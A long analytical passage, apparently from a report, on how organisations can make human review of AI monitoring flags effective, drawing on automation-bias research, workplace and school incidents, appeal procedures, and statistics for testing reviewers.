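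On factual questions, participants who exchanged more than one message with the model were less likely to answer correctly. Some of the team's success may have come from participants answering when they knew the answer and otherwise accepting the model's. If so, a manager would gain more from a maintenance log than from a longer exchange with the monitoring software. The original records may have helped the child-welfare staff in Allegheny County in the same way.

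Telling reviewers to look for more evidence is not enough. In another of Recchia and colleagues' experiments, people researched a model's answers online and became more confident in them, even when the answers were wrong. Some participants also had guidance from the model on how to check its claims, but they did no better overall. People may have just looked for evidence that supported the model's answer.

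The procedure should therefore name the evidence that would count against the flag. "Was the workstation out of order at 2.15?" is a better question than "Is there supporting evidence?" Checking for this evidence takes up most of a review. At the haulage firm, checking the vehicle's records and speaking to the driver take eight of the ten minutes. A firm that can't do this for every flag should at least do it before any disciplinary action.

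### Prompts, explanations and confidence scores

Software can also push reviewers to consider the opposite conclusion. Recchia and colleagues had 192 people answer difficult questions with help from a language model that was right 75% of the time. Before talking to the model, half of them read its arguments for both possible answers. This made them more accurate when the model was wrong, but gave them no overall advantage.

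That result may be more promising for monitoring than it looks. At the haulage firm's lower threshold, 77% of flags are false, so reviewers would need help spotting errors far more often than in the experiment. For a camera, the screen might list innocent explanations, such as a vape or a sandwich, beside the reported phone. But written arguments about hard questions are very different from video clips, and the idea needs a trial with real reviewers.

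A more forceful approach is to make people think about a case for some time before they can decide. Sterz and colleagues cite research in which this partly countered the influence of the system's answer but made people like the system less. A manager who resents a compulsory 30-second wait could spend it reading email instead of thinking about the case.

Studies of explanations have had contradictory results. In a 2021 experiment described in the European Union report, 220 clinicians chose antidepressants for fictional patients with recommendations from a system. Their choices became significantly less accurate when the recommendation was wrong and came with a limited but easily understood explanation. Another study found that explanations could reduce overreliance, and that people valued them most when the task was hard, the explanation was simple and a correct answer earned money.

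Perhaps an explanation helps when it makes the flag easier to check but misleads when it only makes the flag sound reasonable, which would reconcile these findings. If the system mistakes a sandwich for a phone, a still image with the object outlined lets a manager see the error at once. A description such as "hand near face for four seconds" may be true of either object, so it wouldn't reveal the error.

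The EU report recommends confidence scores too, but Sterz and colleagues describe the benefits as inconsistent. A confidence score of 97% from a camera could badly mislead a reviewer if only 23% of the camera's flags are right. Showing how often similar flags have proved correct at that firm would be more honest. The firm would have to keep the figure up to date, and a low figure might lead some reviewers to reject true flags out of habit.

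### A second reviewer

Under the "four-eyes principle", two people must approve an important decision. The second can check the first one's decision, or each can judge the case without knowing what the other thinks. Judging independently keeps the first reviewer from swaying the second.

The haulage firm's careful reviewer makes 162 right findings and 119 wrong ones a month. If the firm requires two such reviewers to agree and their mistakes are unrelated, the wrong findings fall to 24, while the right ones fall only to 146. Two deferential reviewers who had to agree would still make 380 wrong findings, more than three times as many as the careful reviewer alone. Adding a second reviewer is therefore a poor substitute for fixing whatever makes the first one defer.

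Even two careful reviewers would probably do worse than this calculation suggests, because they tend to make the same mistakes. If a vape looks like a phone in a blurred clip, it will look like one to both of them. Each may also try less hard because the other is checking, as the pairs in Skitka's flight simulator may have done. Giving the second reviewer different evidence, such as the driver's account, would make the two judgements more independent.

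Having both people review everything would double the 129 hours of work. The firm could instead send the second reviewer only the 281 flags that the first confirmed, which would take about 47 hours, but the second reviewer would then know the first one's answer. Mixing in some rejected flags would hide that answer and add a modest amount of work.

### Caseload, rotation and training

Reviewers may dislike checking every case, even when the law or fairness requires it. In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025), small groups of computer scientists and psychologists had 20 minutes to check an AI system's grades for 82 student answers, which left less than 15 seconds for each. Many tried to check every answer and found this ineffective and frustrating. They preferred to concentrate on borderline grades or on the system's known weaknesses.

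Concentrating on borderline cases suits someone auditing a system, but it is risky when each flag can hurt a particular person. A driver wrongly flagged with high confidence would be the least likely to get a proper check. Limiting the number of cases per shift, with other work in between, is a better response to frustration. Faas and colleagues also recommend clear responsibilities and contact with other reviewers. Their workshops can show what reviewers want, but not whether these changes would help them catch more errors.

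Rotation could mean switching tasks during a shift, which may help people stay attentive, or replacing reviewers every year or two, before they grow too close to the managers whose flags they check. Both ideas are plausible, but they are based on general reasoning about attention and incentives. Replacing reviewers also loses experience, so it would be sensible to stagger the changes so that some experienced people remain on the team.

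Training has better experimental support. In Skitka's simulator, training cut errors of commission by about a third but did not reduce errors of omission. According to the EU report, seeing a system fail during training can also reduce the bias. New reviewers at the haulage firm should therefore practise on clips that the camera got wrong.

But the doctors in Pakistan did worse with faulty advice despite their course on AI. Laux and Ruschemeier also list motivational and organisational causes of the bias, which training can't remove. A reviewer may understand the bias and still approve a doubtful flag to keep a manager happy.

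### What an override costs the reviewer

Between 2014 and 2019, Polish employment offices used an algorithm to sort job seekers into three categories that determined how much help they got. Advisers had the formal authority to change a category but often could not use it, because they had heavy workloads and no clear guidelines on when to do so. Some local managers also discouraged or prohibited changes because they feared scrutiny from higher authorities.

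Reviewers also tend to serve whoever employs them. The European Union report describes a study by the European Commission's research service involving 1,400 professionals in recruitment and lending. They were no more likely to follow a system designed to be fair than one that wasn't, and they tended to put the company's interests before fairness. If a vendor employs the reviewers, they may not want to show how often its product fails. If they work for the monitored person's manager, they may put output first. A large company can place reviewers in a separate department, and two depots of a smaller company could review each other's flags.

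Many organisations ask for a written reason only when a reviewer rejects a flag. This may prevent careless overrides that could leave a dangerous driver on the road, but Sterz and colleagues warn that people who have to file a report after overriding a system may avoid overriding it if they think they would struggle to explain why. In Beck and colleagues' experiment, extra work also seems to have discouraged rejections, even correct ones.

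The fairest solution is to require the same short reason for confirmations and rejections. If the careful reviewer at the haulage firm already explains every rejection, explaining the 281 confirmations at one minute each would add less than five hours a month. Reviewers could still write "clip shows phone" every time, but the record of a wrong confirmation would at least show who made it and what reason they gave.

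Some overrides will be wrong, and the organisation should decide in advance how to handle them. It makes sense to ask whether the reviewer looked at the available evidence and reached a reasonable conclusion, and to punish only carelessness. The same standard should apply to a reviewer who confirms a mistaken flag. If only failed overrides lead to an inquiry, reviewers will soon learn that agreeing with the system is safer.

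### Nurses and AI alerts

Nurses have fought over these rules more openly than most workers. Becker's Hospital Review's *Nurses vs. AI* relays a 2023 Wall Street Journal report about Melissa Beebe, a cancer nurse at UC Davis Medical Center in California. An alert indicated that one of her patients had sepsis. Beebe was sure the alert was wrong and that the algorithm had not accounted for the patient's leukaemia. But hospital rules required nurses to follow the sepsis protocol after an alert, and she would have needed a doctor's approval to override it.

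There is a reasonable case for such a rule, since untreated sepsis can kill within hours and a doctor's approval adds a second review of the riskier decision. But following the protocol can also do harm, for example by giving large amounts of fluid to a dialysis patient whose body can't get rid of it. A safer rule would let the nurse examine the patient and pause any step that looks dangerous, while requiring a doctor to respond within minutes. It should also protect nurses from discipline for reasonable objections that turn out to be wrong.

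The power to override an alert is of limited use to nurses who can't tell why it sounded. In Scientific American, Beebe describes the BioButton, a wearable sensor whose notifications reported changes in vital signs without giving specifics. Beebe often followed up on its alarms and found no problem.

Healthcare Brew (2024) reports a survey by National Nurses United, a US union, in which 40% of respondents said they could not override algorithmic predictions of patient outcomes. *AI Comes for Nursing* (Wells and Park, 2026), a report for the AI Now Institute, suggests that the problem extends beyond clinical alerts. It begins with a fictional nurse, based on several real nurses' experiences, who spends a week looking for somebody who can override the scheduling software and ends up working a shift she had asked not to work. The union and the institute are both critical of how hospitals use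 AI, and the survey's respondents may not be typical. The survey figure also doesn't show whether the software, a hospital rule or a manager prevented the override, and each would need a different remedy.

National Nurses United demands a right to override such technology when clinically appropriate, "without the threat of discipline or discharge". Some nurses have won related protections in their contracts:

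- At Mission Hospital in North Carolina, the 2024 contract prevents the hospital from using AI without the union's approval, according to the union's account in Healthcare Brew.
- At Montefiore in New York, nurses returned from a 41-day strike in February 2026 with a contract that bars the hospital from requiring AI that overrides reasonable clinical decisions.
- At Allegheny General Hospital in Pittsburgh, nurses won AI protections in a new contract in autumn 2026, as reported in the Pittsburgh Post-Gazette's *Pittsburgh nurses win AI guiderails as use of the technology soars* (2026).

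Montefiore's clause comes closest to protecting a nurse's judgement at the bedside, but "reasonable" is open to argument. Agreements of this kind may also fail to cover contractors' tools, as a dispute over another part of the contract shows. According to The Rupture Brief's *Montefiore Nurses File a Second Grievance Over Jobs Sent to Datavant* (2026), the hospital moved the work of 12 nurses who dealt with insurance paperwork to a contractor. The hospital calls the contractor's program nonclinical, and its executives say they do not know exactly which technology the contractor uses. On the hospital's account, the contract's AI protections may not apply. An agreement should therefore cover contractors' tools and require the hospital to find out what they are. It should also name somebody on every shift who can override them.

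### Institutionalised distrust

Sterz and colleagues' conditions describe what a good reviewer needs. Johann Laux, an Oxford researcher who also co-wrote the study of automation bias in the AI Act, plans for reviewers who fall short. Laux's "institutionalised distrust" borrows from democratic theory. Citizens can reasonably trust a government partly because elections and courts don't depend on politicians being honest. People could trust human oversight for similar reasons if its design took into account that overseers can fail.

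Laux proposes six principles, which an organisation that monitors people could apply as follows:

- Justification. It explains in writing why it needs the system and what it expects from it.
- Periodic mandates. Reviewers and auditors serve for a fixed term, so that they are less likely to adopt the organisation's interests as their own.
- Collective decisions. More than one person decides serious cases.
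- Limited competence. No single body controls all of the oversight. The team that reviews flags would not also set the threshold and hear appeals.
- Justiciability and accountability. People can challenge the organisation in court.
- Transparency. It discloses how the review works, whether reviewers themselves rely on AI, and how well they performed when somebody tested them.

These principles would have made it harder to hide the problems in Poland, where local managers blocked overrides that the rules allowed. They are also demanding, and Laux developed them mainly for public institutions. A haulage firm with one transport manager can't set up several independent bodies, but it could still publish its reasons and ask an outsider to look at serious cases.

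Collective decisions have their own weakness, since three managers who all put output first will probably reach the same conclusion as one. The EU report similarly warns that institutionalised distrust may fail if the organisation's norms are biased. Laux describes the principles as scaffolding for local arrangements and doesn't promise that they would make AI risk-free.

Gaube and colleagues, including Laux, developed a more detailed plan for dividing the work. Their 2026 framework separates the task people carry out with an AI system from the oversight of that task. It divides oversight into at least three kinds: systemic oversight, real-time oversight (the correction of single outputs), and compliance oversight, in which an officer enforces laws and contracts and might order the firm to retrain a camera.

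The framework also describes three increasingly ambitious aims: taking over when a system fails, detecting its errors, and working with it so that the two together do better than either alone. An organisation should know which aim it has, because a driver who only has to take over needs different support from a doctor expected to improve on a system's good diagnosis. Gaube and colleagues warn that badly designed oversight can create an illusion of control, in which people are responsible for preventing harm but unable to do so. Their framework is a planning tool, and they list many open questions about how to make oversight effective.

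### A correct review that did not reach the police

When software in Baltimore County mistook a bag of crisps for a gun, the reviewers had the power, the knowledge and the intention to cancel the alert, and they did so quickly. Baltimore County Public Schools' *October 28, 2025 Staff and Community Update* (2025) gives this sequence for the evening of 20 October:

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 7.04 pm | The software sends an alert for review |
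| 7.05–7.06 pm | Two school safety officials and a police department employee review the alert and cancel it |
| 7.17 pm | The principal reports the alert to the school's police officer, who calls the local precinct because it is after school hours |
| 7.23 pm | The first police officer arrives, responding to a report of a suspicious person with a weapon |

The principal therefore reported the alert at least eleven minutes after the reviewers had cancelled it. A member of the police department had helped to cancel it, yet the department still sent armed officers.

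In November 2026, four Black teenagers sued the county, its school board, the vendor Omnilert and individual officials. Their account, summarised in the Lawyers' Committee's *Omnilert Litigation*, largely matches the official times. It also alleges that Omnilert's own reviewers had looked at the image first and missed the error. According to the account, the principal sent the school's police officer a screenshot of the original alert without checking whether it was still active, and officers handcuffed and searched all four teenagers. Early reports mentioned only one student in handcuffs. No court has ruled on these claims.

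If the allegation about Omnilert's reviewers is right, a second review corrected the first, as it should have, and the failure came afterwards. The school system sends alerts and cancellations to principals and other staff "for awareness purposes", so they have no part in the review but can still call the police. It is unclear why the principal had not learned of the cancellation, since the school system's description implies that principals receive cancellations too. A second message doesn't remove the first from somebody's phone, and a screenshot doesn't show whether the alert has since changed.

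The school system promised to cover these notifications in its annual safety training and to have administrators take concerns directly to senior safety staff. The police said they would remind school officers of after-hours procedures. These steps are reasonable, but they rely on frightened people remembering their training. The Lawyers' Committee, which represents the teenagers, suggests stronger safeguards. Under its proposal, the dispatch system would log cancellations automatically, dispatchers would check an alert's status before sending officers, and officers would know that a call had started with an AI alert. Nobody could overrule a cancellation unless designated reviewers agreed.

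The school system could also wait until reviewers have validated an alert before telling principals about it. On that evening, the delay would have been about two minutes, and the principal would never have seen the alert. The restriction should apply only to calls based on an alert, so a principal who sees a gun should still call the police at once, whatever the software reports.

WMAR's *Body cam footage shows officers second guessing AI alert* describes video of the officers questioning the alert at the scene, after they had already arrived with guns drawn.

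Most organisations could make the same mistake with less dramatic results. If a warehouse manager cancels a flag for idle time but the minutes stay in the worker's total, the next flag may still push that worker over the limit for a warning. A cancellation should therefore go automatically to every person and program that received the flag, and the reviewer should be able to see that it arrived.

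## Letting the monitored person answer and appeal

Monitored people should also be told when they are flagged and when the flag is cancelled. At the haulage firm, the driver may be the only one who knows that the object identified as a phone in the clip was a sandwich. The firm should therefore tell the driver about the flag, show the evidence and wait for an answer before it decides anything. An appeal can then catch some of the remaining mistakes. The law gives people some rights to contest automated decisions but leaves most of the practical details to the deployer.

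### Notice of the flag

The firm has to choose which flags to tell drivers about. If it sent a formal notice for all 774 flags a month, the average driver would get one about every six weeks, and many drivers would stop reading them. If it waited until a reviewer had upheld a flag, a driver might have to explain a clip from three weeks earlier. A reasonable compromise is to send an automatic message with the clip the same day, then a formal notice only if the reviewer is inclined to find the driver at fault. An employer investigating theft may need to delay notice so that nobody destroys evidence, but a firm with a camera clip already has it.

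Many notices are too vague or come too late. A driver cannot answer a notice that reads only "Unsafe behaviour detected". The notice should state what the camera reported, when it happened, which rule the driver may have broken and what penalty the firm is considering. California's new law allows the notice to arrive with the penalty, which is too late for the driver's answer to affect the decision.

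Some systems harm people so gradually that there is no single event to report. Wang (2026), in *Digital labour platforms decide who gets to work*, describes freelancers who stay on a platform for months while invitations from clients gradually stop. The platform may have ranked them lower in searches, or demand may have fallen, and the freelancers can't tell which. Wang suggests keeping records that link changes in ranking to dates, job categories and the work available at the time. A deployer could also notify people whenever their score falls by more than a set amount.

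### Evidence that can overturn a flag

The next choice is whether to give people the data behind a flag or only an explanation, which is often of little use on its own for proving a mistake. Drivers contesting a flag need the clip, some footage from before and after it, the vehicle's records and the wording of the rule.

*Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* (Huang and Grote, 2026) distinguishes contesting a past decision from "recourse", which means learning how to get a better decision next time. Computer scientists usually provide recourse through counterfactual explanations, which state what change would have altered the result, for example that a bank would have approved a loan if the applicant had earned $5,000 more. These explanations are easy to produce and understand, but Huang and Grote argue that they are an inefficient way to find errors in the data. For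 example, telling a driver that the camera would not have flagged a hand held ten centimetres lower does not establish what was in the hand.

*Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability* (Freiesleben, Meding and König, 2026) finds a similar weakness in several common types of explanation. For example, an explanation might indicate that asking for a larger loan would have improved an applicant's chances. That looks absurd and may well mean the model is wrong about somebody similar, but the model could still be right about this applicant.

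They argue that other evidence should persuade decision-makers, by their own standards, to reverse a decision. The simplest is proof that the data were wrong. If two drivers swapped lorries and nobody recorded it, the camera may have correctly detected phone use, but the firm blamed the wrong driver. People can also present relevant facts that the system did not use. If software flags a student's work as cheating, the student might show the teacher earlier drafts, handwritten notes or the document's version history.

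Freiesleben and colleagues also want people to know when equally good models disagree about them, which researchers call predictive multiplicity. Suppose the camera's vendor trains ten versions of its model that perform equally well and differ only in choices such as the random starting point. Six of them flag a clip and four do not. Whichever answer the recorded data support, at least four of the ten versions have it wrong. Unless the vendor has a reason to prefer the version it sold, the chance that this version is wrong about the clip is therefore at least about 40%:

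chance of a wrong result ≥ the smaller of (share of models that flag, share that do not)

A driver can't calculate this, so the firm would have to get the figure from the vendor. The figure is also irrelevant to simple rules such as Amazon's count of idle minutes, which have no rival models to compare.

Both papers propose letting people run a limited number of test queries. A warehouse worker could subtract the 20 minutes when the station was jammed and see whether the software would still propose a warning. This would work better for totals and scores than for video.

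Huang and Grote point out that a person who contests a decision has to find the error, whereas developers and deployers are responsible for showing that the model is reliable. A right to answer shouldn't shift that responsibility onto drivers. Once a driver has given a plausible innocent explanation, the firm should have to show why it is wrong.

### Explanations that help people evade detection

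Deployers often worry that giving people detailed reasons will teach them how to avoid getting caught. Wang explains that EU rules require online platforms to disclose the main factors in their rankings but allow them to withhold details that would let people manipulate those rankings.

Employers are right to worry about disclosure when it lets people avoid a flag without changing what they do, for instance by holding a phone below the camera's view. If drivers put their phones away because they learn that the camera looks for them, the firm has got what it wanted. Showing drivers their own clips afterwards reveals little about the camera's blind spots, but unlimited test queries could reveal a lot more, which is a good reason to limit them. In a fraud case, where the evidence might expose the detection method, a representative or an independent expert could examine it in confidence. Employers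 can easily overuse secrecy, so one that refuses to share evidence should have to say what harm it expects from sharing it.

### What a reply is worth

The deadline for a driver's reply is also a compromise. One day is too short to get help from a union, but after a month the driver may have forgotten the journey and the firm may have deleted the footage. Five working days seems reasonable for a camera clip, provided the firm keeps all the footage until any appeal is over. Drivers should be able to answer in writing or in person, since some will explain themselves much better aloud.

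The usual failure at this stage is that the reviewer has already decided and treats the reply as a formality. It may help if the reviewer records only a provisional finding and the question the driver's answer could settle.

At the lower alert threshold, the firm's careful reviewer makes 162 right findings of fault and 119 wrong ones a month. Suppose the reviewer can reach these findings from the clip and the vehicle's records alone, and then asks the driver to respond to each one. Suppose also that the reviewer drops 70% of the wrong findings and 10% of the right ones after reading the replies. That leaves 146 right findings and 36 wrong ones, which raises the share that are right from 58% to 80%.

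Both percentages are assumptions. Guilty drivers also have an incentive to invent sandwiches, so the reviewer may excuse more than 10% of them:

| Guilty drivers excused | Right findings left | Wrong findings left | Share that is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 146 | 36 | 80% |
| 30% | 113 | 36 | 76% |
| 50% | 81 | 36 | 69% |
| 70% | 49 | 36 | 58% |

In the last row, the reviewer believes guilty and innocent drivers equally often, so the replies make the findings no more reliable and merely reduce their number. The ratio of right to wrong findings changes as follows:

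ratio after replies = ratio before × (share of right findings that survive ÷ share of wrong findings that survive)

With the original assumptions, this is 1.36 × (0.9 ÷ 0.3), or about 4.1 correct findings for each wrong one. Replies therefore help only as far as the reviewer can tell true explanations from false ones.

The share that is right also doesn't show how many guilty drivers are let off. If the reviewer excuses 10% of guilty drivers, the firm lets off 16 of them to clear 83 innocent ones. If the reviewer excuses 50%, the firm lets off 81 to clear the same 83. Many people would still accept that when the penalty is dismissal, but they might not when it is a short refresher course.

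Hearing the drivers need not take much longer than the review the firm had already planned. Watching the clip and checking the records takes five minutes per flag, or about 65 hours for all 774 flags. If each of the 281 conversations takes fifteen minutes, they add about 70 hours. The total is about 135 hours, compared with 129 hours for a full review of every flag.

### Why an appeal afterwards does less

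In 1985, the US Supreme Court considered whether public employers could dismiss employees and hear their side only afterwards. A school board in Cleveland had dismissed James Loudermill, a security guard, for concealing a conviction for grand larceny. He said he had believed the conviction was for a misdemeanour. A referee recommended giving him his job back, but the civil service commission upheld the dismissal about nine months after he appealed. Another Ohio school board dismissed Richard Donnelly, a bus mechanic, for failing an eye test. The commission spent a year on a dispute about whether he had appealed in time, then reinstated him without back pay.

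The court held that both men should have had a chance to respond before losing their jobs. Dismissals often involve disputed facts, so hearing the employee helps the employer get them right. Even when the facts are clear, dismissal may be too harsh, and the court thought employers were likely to consider this only before the dismissal took effect. The first hearing could be simple because a full one would follow. If an employee seemed dangerous, the employer could suspend them with pay in the meantime.

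The ruling covers only public employees whom the law protects from dismissal without cause. A private US haulage firm could ignore it, but the reasoning applies equally well to a lorry driver. Loudermill's case also shows that a hearing may not change the outcome, since the commission heard his explanation and still upheld the dismissal.

An appeal also helps only the people who make one. Suppose the haulage firm offered appeals instead of asking for replies, and an appeal was just as good at clearing innocent drivers. If one in five of the 119 wrongly blamed drivers appealed, the firm would clear about 17 of them, compared with 83 if it asked everyone for a reply. A small number of appeals therefore doesn't show that the decisions were right. The one in five is an assumption too, and there is little solid evidence on how often monitored workers appeal.

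Fear of reprisal is one plausible reason people stay silent. A manager can punish a driver for appealing by offering worse shifts, and an agency can stop calling a temporary worker without giving a reason. If the firm routinely asks every driver for a reply, answering doesn't mark anyone as a troublemaker. It would also help to let representatives file appeals, to keep the names of people who appeal from the managers who allocate shifts, and to promise that an appeal can never lead to a harsher penalty.

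### The decision and the appeal

After considering the reply, the reviewer should give a decision with reasons. A few sentences are enough if they say which evidence settled the matter and why the driver's explanation did or didn't change the result. A stock sentence such as "We have carefully considered your comments" doesn't show that anyone read the reply. If the reviewer rejects the sandwich explanation because another camera shows a lit screen, telling the driver this makes clear what an appeal would have to disprove.

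The firm should choose someone to hear the appeal who took no part in the original decision, doesn't report to the person who made it, and can reverse it. A small firm may need somebody from outside. A panel of fellow workers, like Amazon's at Staten Island, could also hear appeals, provided that agency staff can use it too.

An independent person can still miss an error that only software would make. Lyons, Velloso and Miller (2021), in *Conceptualising Contestability*, analysed submissions on Australia's proposed AI ethics framework. People disagreed about what a right to contest should involve, but the processes they described resembled those for contesting human decisions. An ordinary grievance procedure is a good way to find out whether a manager was careless or held a grudge. Somebody hearing an appeal against what a camera flagged also needs to know that the camera confuses vapes with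 phones, and needs access to similar clips.

While the appeal is pending, the firm should normally suspend the penalty. A warning shouldn't count towards dismissal, and pay should continue. The firm could still give a driver other work if there is good evidence of danger. Some guilty drivers will appeal just to gain time, so the firm should hear appeals quickly, perhaps within two weeks. If the firm misses its own deadline, the penalty should lapse. Otherwise the firm loses nothing by delaying, while a driver who eventually wins may already have lost a home or found another job.

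### The Uber Eats selfie checks

Pa Edrissa Manjang began delivering food for Uber Eats in Oxfordshire in November 2019. From March 2020, the app required couriers to take a selfie before they could work, and facial recognition software checked it. According to HR Magazine's *Uber Eats driver wins payout for racially biased AI checks*, the app kept prompting Manjang for new pictures because it did not recognise him, although his appearance had not changed. After another failed check in 2021, an automated process removed him from the platform. According to his lawyers at Bates Wells, Uber Eats told him it had found "continued mismatches".

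The app let Manjang try again, but this did not let him answer, because each new selfie went to the same software. If the software was poor at recognising his face, it would probably fail again, and each failure would count as further evidence against him. Microsoft, whose technology the app used, had admitted in 2020 that its facial recognition worked less well for people from ethnic minorities. A person might have settled the matter in a minute by comparing two photographs.

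Uber said its check "includes robust human review", according to Biometric Update's *Uber Eats settles driver’s biometric ID verification discrimination case*. If the selfies were of Manjang, as he maintained, that review failed him, because either nobody looked at them before Uber removed him or somebody looked and didn't correct the mistake.

Manjang then took Uber Eats to an employment tribunal. Personnel Today reports that he claimed indirect race discrimination, harassment and victimisation in October 2021. Uber Eats tried to have the claim struck out, but the judge refused in 2022 and largely confirmed that decision in September 2023. The case was still in its preliminary stages when the two sides settled in March 2024, before a planned 17-day hearing. BBC News' *Payout for Uber Eats driver over face scan bias case* notes that Uber Eats had reinstated him by then. The Equality and Human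 Rights Commission, Britain's equality regulator, and a couriers' union had funded the case, and few couriers could count on such help.

Because of the settlement, the tribunal never decided whether the software discriminated. It also never ruled on Manjang's claim of victimisation, which in British law means treating someone badly because they complained about discrimination.

### Correcting the record and finding patterns

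When a driver wins an appeal, the firm has to decide whether to erase the flag or mark it as overturned. A marked flag may still make a manager suspicious, but if the firm erases everything, it can't learn from its mistakes. It could remove the flag from the driver's file and keep a copy without the driver's name to check the camera. The firm should also repay lost wages, which Donnelly never got, and restore any score or bonus that depended on the flag.

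A successful appeal or cancelled flag can leave the underlying fault in place, and drivers who never appealed will still have warnings on file because of it. The firm therefore needs a way for drivers and representatives to report a suspected pattern. It might agree to check every similar flag, including uncontested ones, after three successful appeals with the same cause.

Patterns of discrimination are especially hard for one person to see. A courier whose selfies fail identity checks doesn't know how often other people's fail. To find a pattern, representatives or a regulator would need failure rates for different groups, which the deployer could share without naming anyone. The deployer also has to choose who investigates. If reports go only to the department that bought the system, that department may treat every case as an exception.

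### Feeling fairly treated and getting the right result

A right to appeal can make a process seem fairer without correcting any mistakes. In *Disentangling Fairness Perceptions in Algorithmic Decision-Making*, Yurrita, Draws and colleagues (2023) asked 267 people to read about Kim, a fictional applicant refused a bank loan. Some read that Kim could object and add information, some read that a different person could make a new decision, and some read nothing about contesting the refusal. Both forms of appeal made people rate the procedure as fairer, with no significant difference between the two.

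These people were judging somebody else's treatment, and they never learned whether an appeal succeeded or whether the bank had been wrong to refuse Kim. They gave low ratings even when Kim could appeal. On a scale from −3 to 3, they rated Kim's chance to have a say at −1.84 without an appeal, −0.81 with a chance to object and −0.65 with a new decision-maker. Ratings of Kim's influence on the outcome stayed below −1 in every version.

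Human oversight of the original decision had no detectable effect on how fair the procedure seemed. The person in that scenario checked only cases where the system had low confidence, which may have seemed too little to matter. But when Yurrita, Verma and colleagues (2025) asked 223 people about a city's search for illegal holiday rentals in *Towards Effective Human Intervention in Algorithmic Decision-Making*, people considered a human working with an AI system more able and more benevolent than the system alone. Those who rated the decision-maker's ability higher also tended to find the process fairer.

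*Fair and Responsible AI* (2021) concludes from earlier psychological research on procedures that the design of an appeal may matter as well as its existence. It is hard to say which features matter most, because the two forms of appeal in the loan experiment had similar effects.

The best recent evidence on AI scoring at work is a November 2025 survey of more than 700 British call-centre workers, reported in *AI Now Scores Every Call, and Workers Cannot See the Rules* (Pannini and Benassi, 2026). In telecoms and finance, 81.3% of workers had their voices recorded constantly, which typically includes software that analyses the sentiment of each call. Supervisors used to listen to a sample of calls, but the software can score all of them. Some workers reported unexplained drops in their scores.

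Pannini and Benassi also interviewed union representatives from eight call centres, who told them that these scores could change variable pay by up to 40%, or £120 on a monthly bonus of £300. In some centres workers can ask a manager to review a call with a bad score, while in others reviews are hard to get. Workers seem to feel less negative about the software where they can challenge scores more easily and a manager can correct them.

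Centres that let staff challenge their scores may also treat them better in other ways, and the interviews can't separate the two effects. The interviews also don't show that the corrected scores are more accurate. Many managers seem to understand little about how the software works, so some may raise a score simply to satisfy the worker who complained. That worker will probably feel fairly treated, but colleagues who were too nervous to complain will keep their wrong scores and lose part of their bonus.

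## Testing whether human judgement changes outcomes

Nobody at those call centres can say whether a manager's corrected score is more accurate than the software's, because nobody knows the right score. Most organisations are equally unable to say whether their reviewers improve decisions. The ICO's *Update to automated decision making guidance* (2026), a draft impact assessment, cites a government survey of organisations that use AI, in which 84% said they check its outputs and 67% reported significant checking. But these figures are self-reported, and a manager who glances at every warning before approving it could truthfully claim to check them.

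### How often reviewers override the system

The override rate is the easiest measure to collect. A perfect reviewer at the invented haulage firm would override the 77% of flags that are false at the lower threshold. The table compares that reviewer with the careful one, the deferential one and one who decides by tossing a coin.

| Reviewer | Flags overridden | Overrides that are right | False flags cancelled | True flags confirmed |
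|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 77% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Careful | 64% | 96% | 80% | 90% |
| Deferential | 16% | 97% | 20% | 98% |
| Coin | 50% | 77% | 50% | 50% |

The override rate alone makes the coin look far more independent than the deferential reviewer and not much worse than the careful one. The firm can't interpret that rate until it knows how many flags were false. According to the European Union report on human oversight, an external audit of VioGén, a Spanish system that assesses the risk of domestic violence, found that police followed its recommendations in 95% of cases. This could be because the police deferred to the system or because it was usually right.

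Checking whether the overrides were correct doesn't solve the problem, because the deferential reviewer does slightly better on this than the careful one. Someone who rarely cancels a flag cancels mostly the obvious mistakes. The deferential reviewer's 475 wrong findings are all among the confirmations, so an auditor who samples only overrides, perhaps because they seem riskier, will never see those errors.

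A change in a reviewer's override rate is still worth investigating. If the rate falls from 64% to 30% while the camera and the drivers stay the same, the reviewer has probably started checking less.

### Time, agreement and appeals

Time per case can show that a review was inadequate, but not that it was good. A manager who confirms a flag after 20 seconds can't have watched all of a two-minute clip, while one who takes half an hour may have been doing other work. It also helps to compare the time spent on confirmed and cancelled flags. If a manager spends eight minutes on the flags they cancel and one minute on those they confirm, they are probably investigating only the flags they already doubt.

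The firm can also have two reviewers judge the same flags without seeing each other's answers. Frequent disagreement may mean that a rule is unclear, for example about holding a phone at a red light. But reviewers who approve nearly everything will agree most of the time. If their mistakes are unrelated, two careful reviewers would agree on 71% of the firm's flags and two deferential ones on 75%. Cohen's kappa, a standard statistic, corrects for the agreement that would occur by chance:

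κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

Careful pair: (0.713 − 0.538) ÷ (1 − 0.538) = 0.38

Deferential pair: (0.745 − 0.734) ÷ (1 − 0.734) = 0.04

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more agreement than expected by chance, so the deferential pair's agreement is little better than chance. However, kappa can't reveal errors that both reviewers make, such as mistaking every vape for a phone.

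The success rate of appeals is even harder to interpret. A high rate could mean that reviewers are careless, or that only drivers with excellent evidence appeal. A low rate could mean that reviewers are good, or that the appeal panel sides with the firm. Appeals also miss real phone use that a reviewer excused, since no driver will contest that. To find what appeals miss, an outsider could re-examine a random sample of uncontested findings.

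### Seeded cases

A seeded case has a known right answer, and a tester places it among the real ones. Suppose the firm gives a reviewer 60 flags that it knows to be false, spread over three months, and the reviewer cancels 45 of them, or 75%. The uncertainty in that figure depends on the number of cases:

standard error = √(0.75 × 0.25 ÷ 60) = 0.056

Taking 1.96 standard errors either side of the estimate gives a 95% interval of 64% to 86%. The Wilson method, which is more accurate for small samples, gives 63% to 84%. The reviewer may therefore be missing anywhere from about one false flag in six to more than one in three.

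Telling a reviewer who catches 75% of false flags from one who catches 85% takes far more cases:

cases per reviewer = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

= 7.85 × (0.1875 + 0.1275) ÷ 0.01 ≈ 247

The 7.85 gives the test an 80% chance of detecting a real difference and a 5% chance of reporting one when there is none. At 60 cases a quarter, the firm would need just over a year to compare two reviewers. Checking one reviewer against a fixed standard of 85% takes fewer cases, about 115 if the reviewer's true rate is 75%.

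Small tests are much better at detecting reviewers who accept flags without checking them. The deferential reviewer would cancel only about 12 of the 60 false flags, with an interval of 12% to 32%, which is far from overlapping the other reviewer's. A firm with few cases should use them to find out whether its reviewers are checking at all, not to rank competent reviewers.

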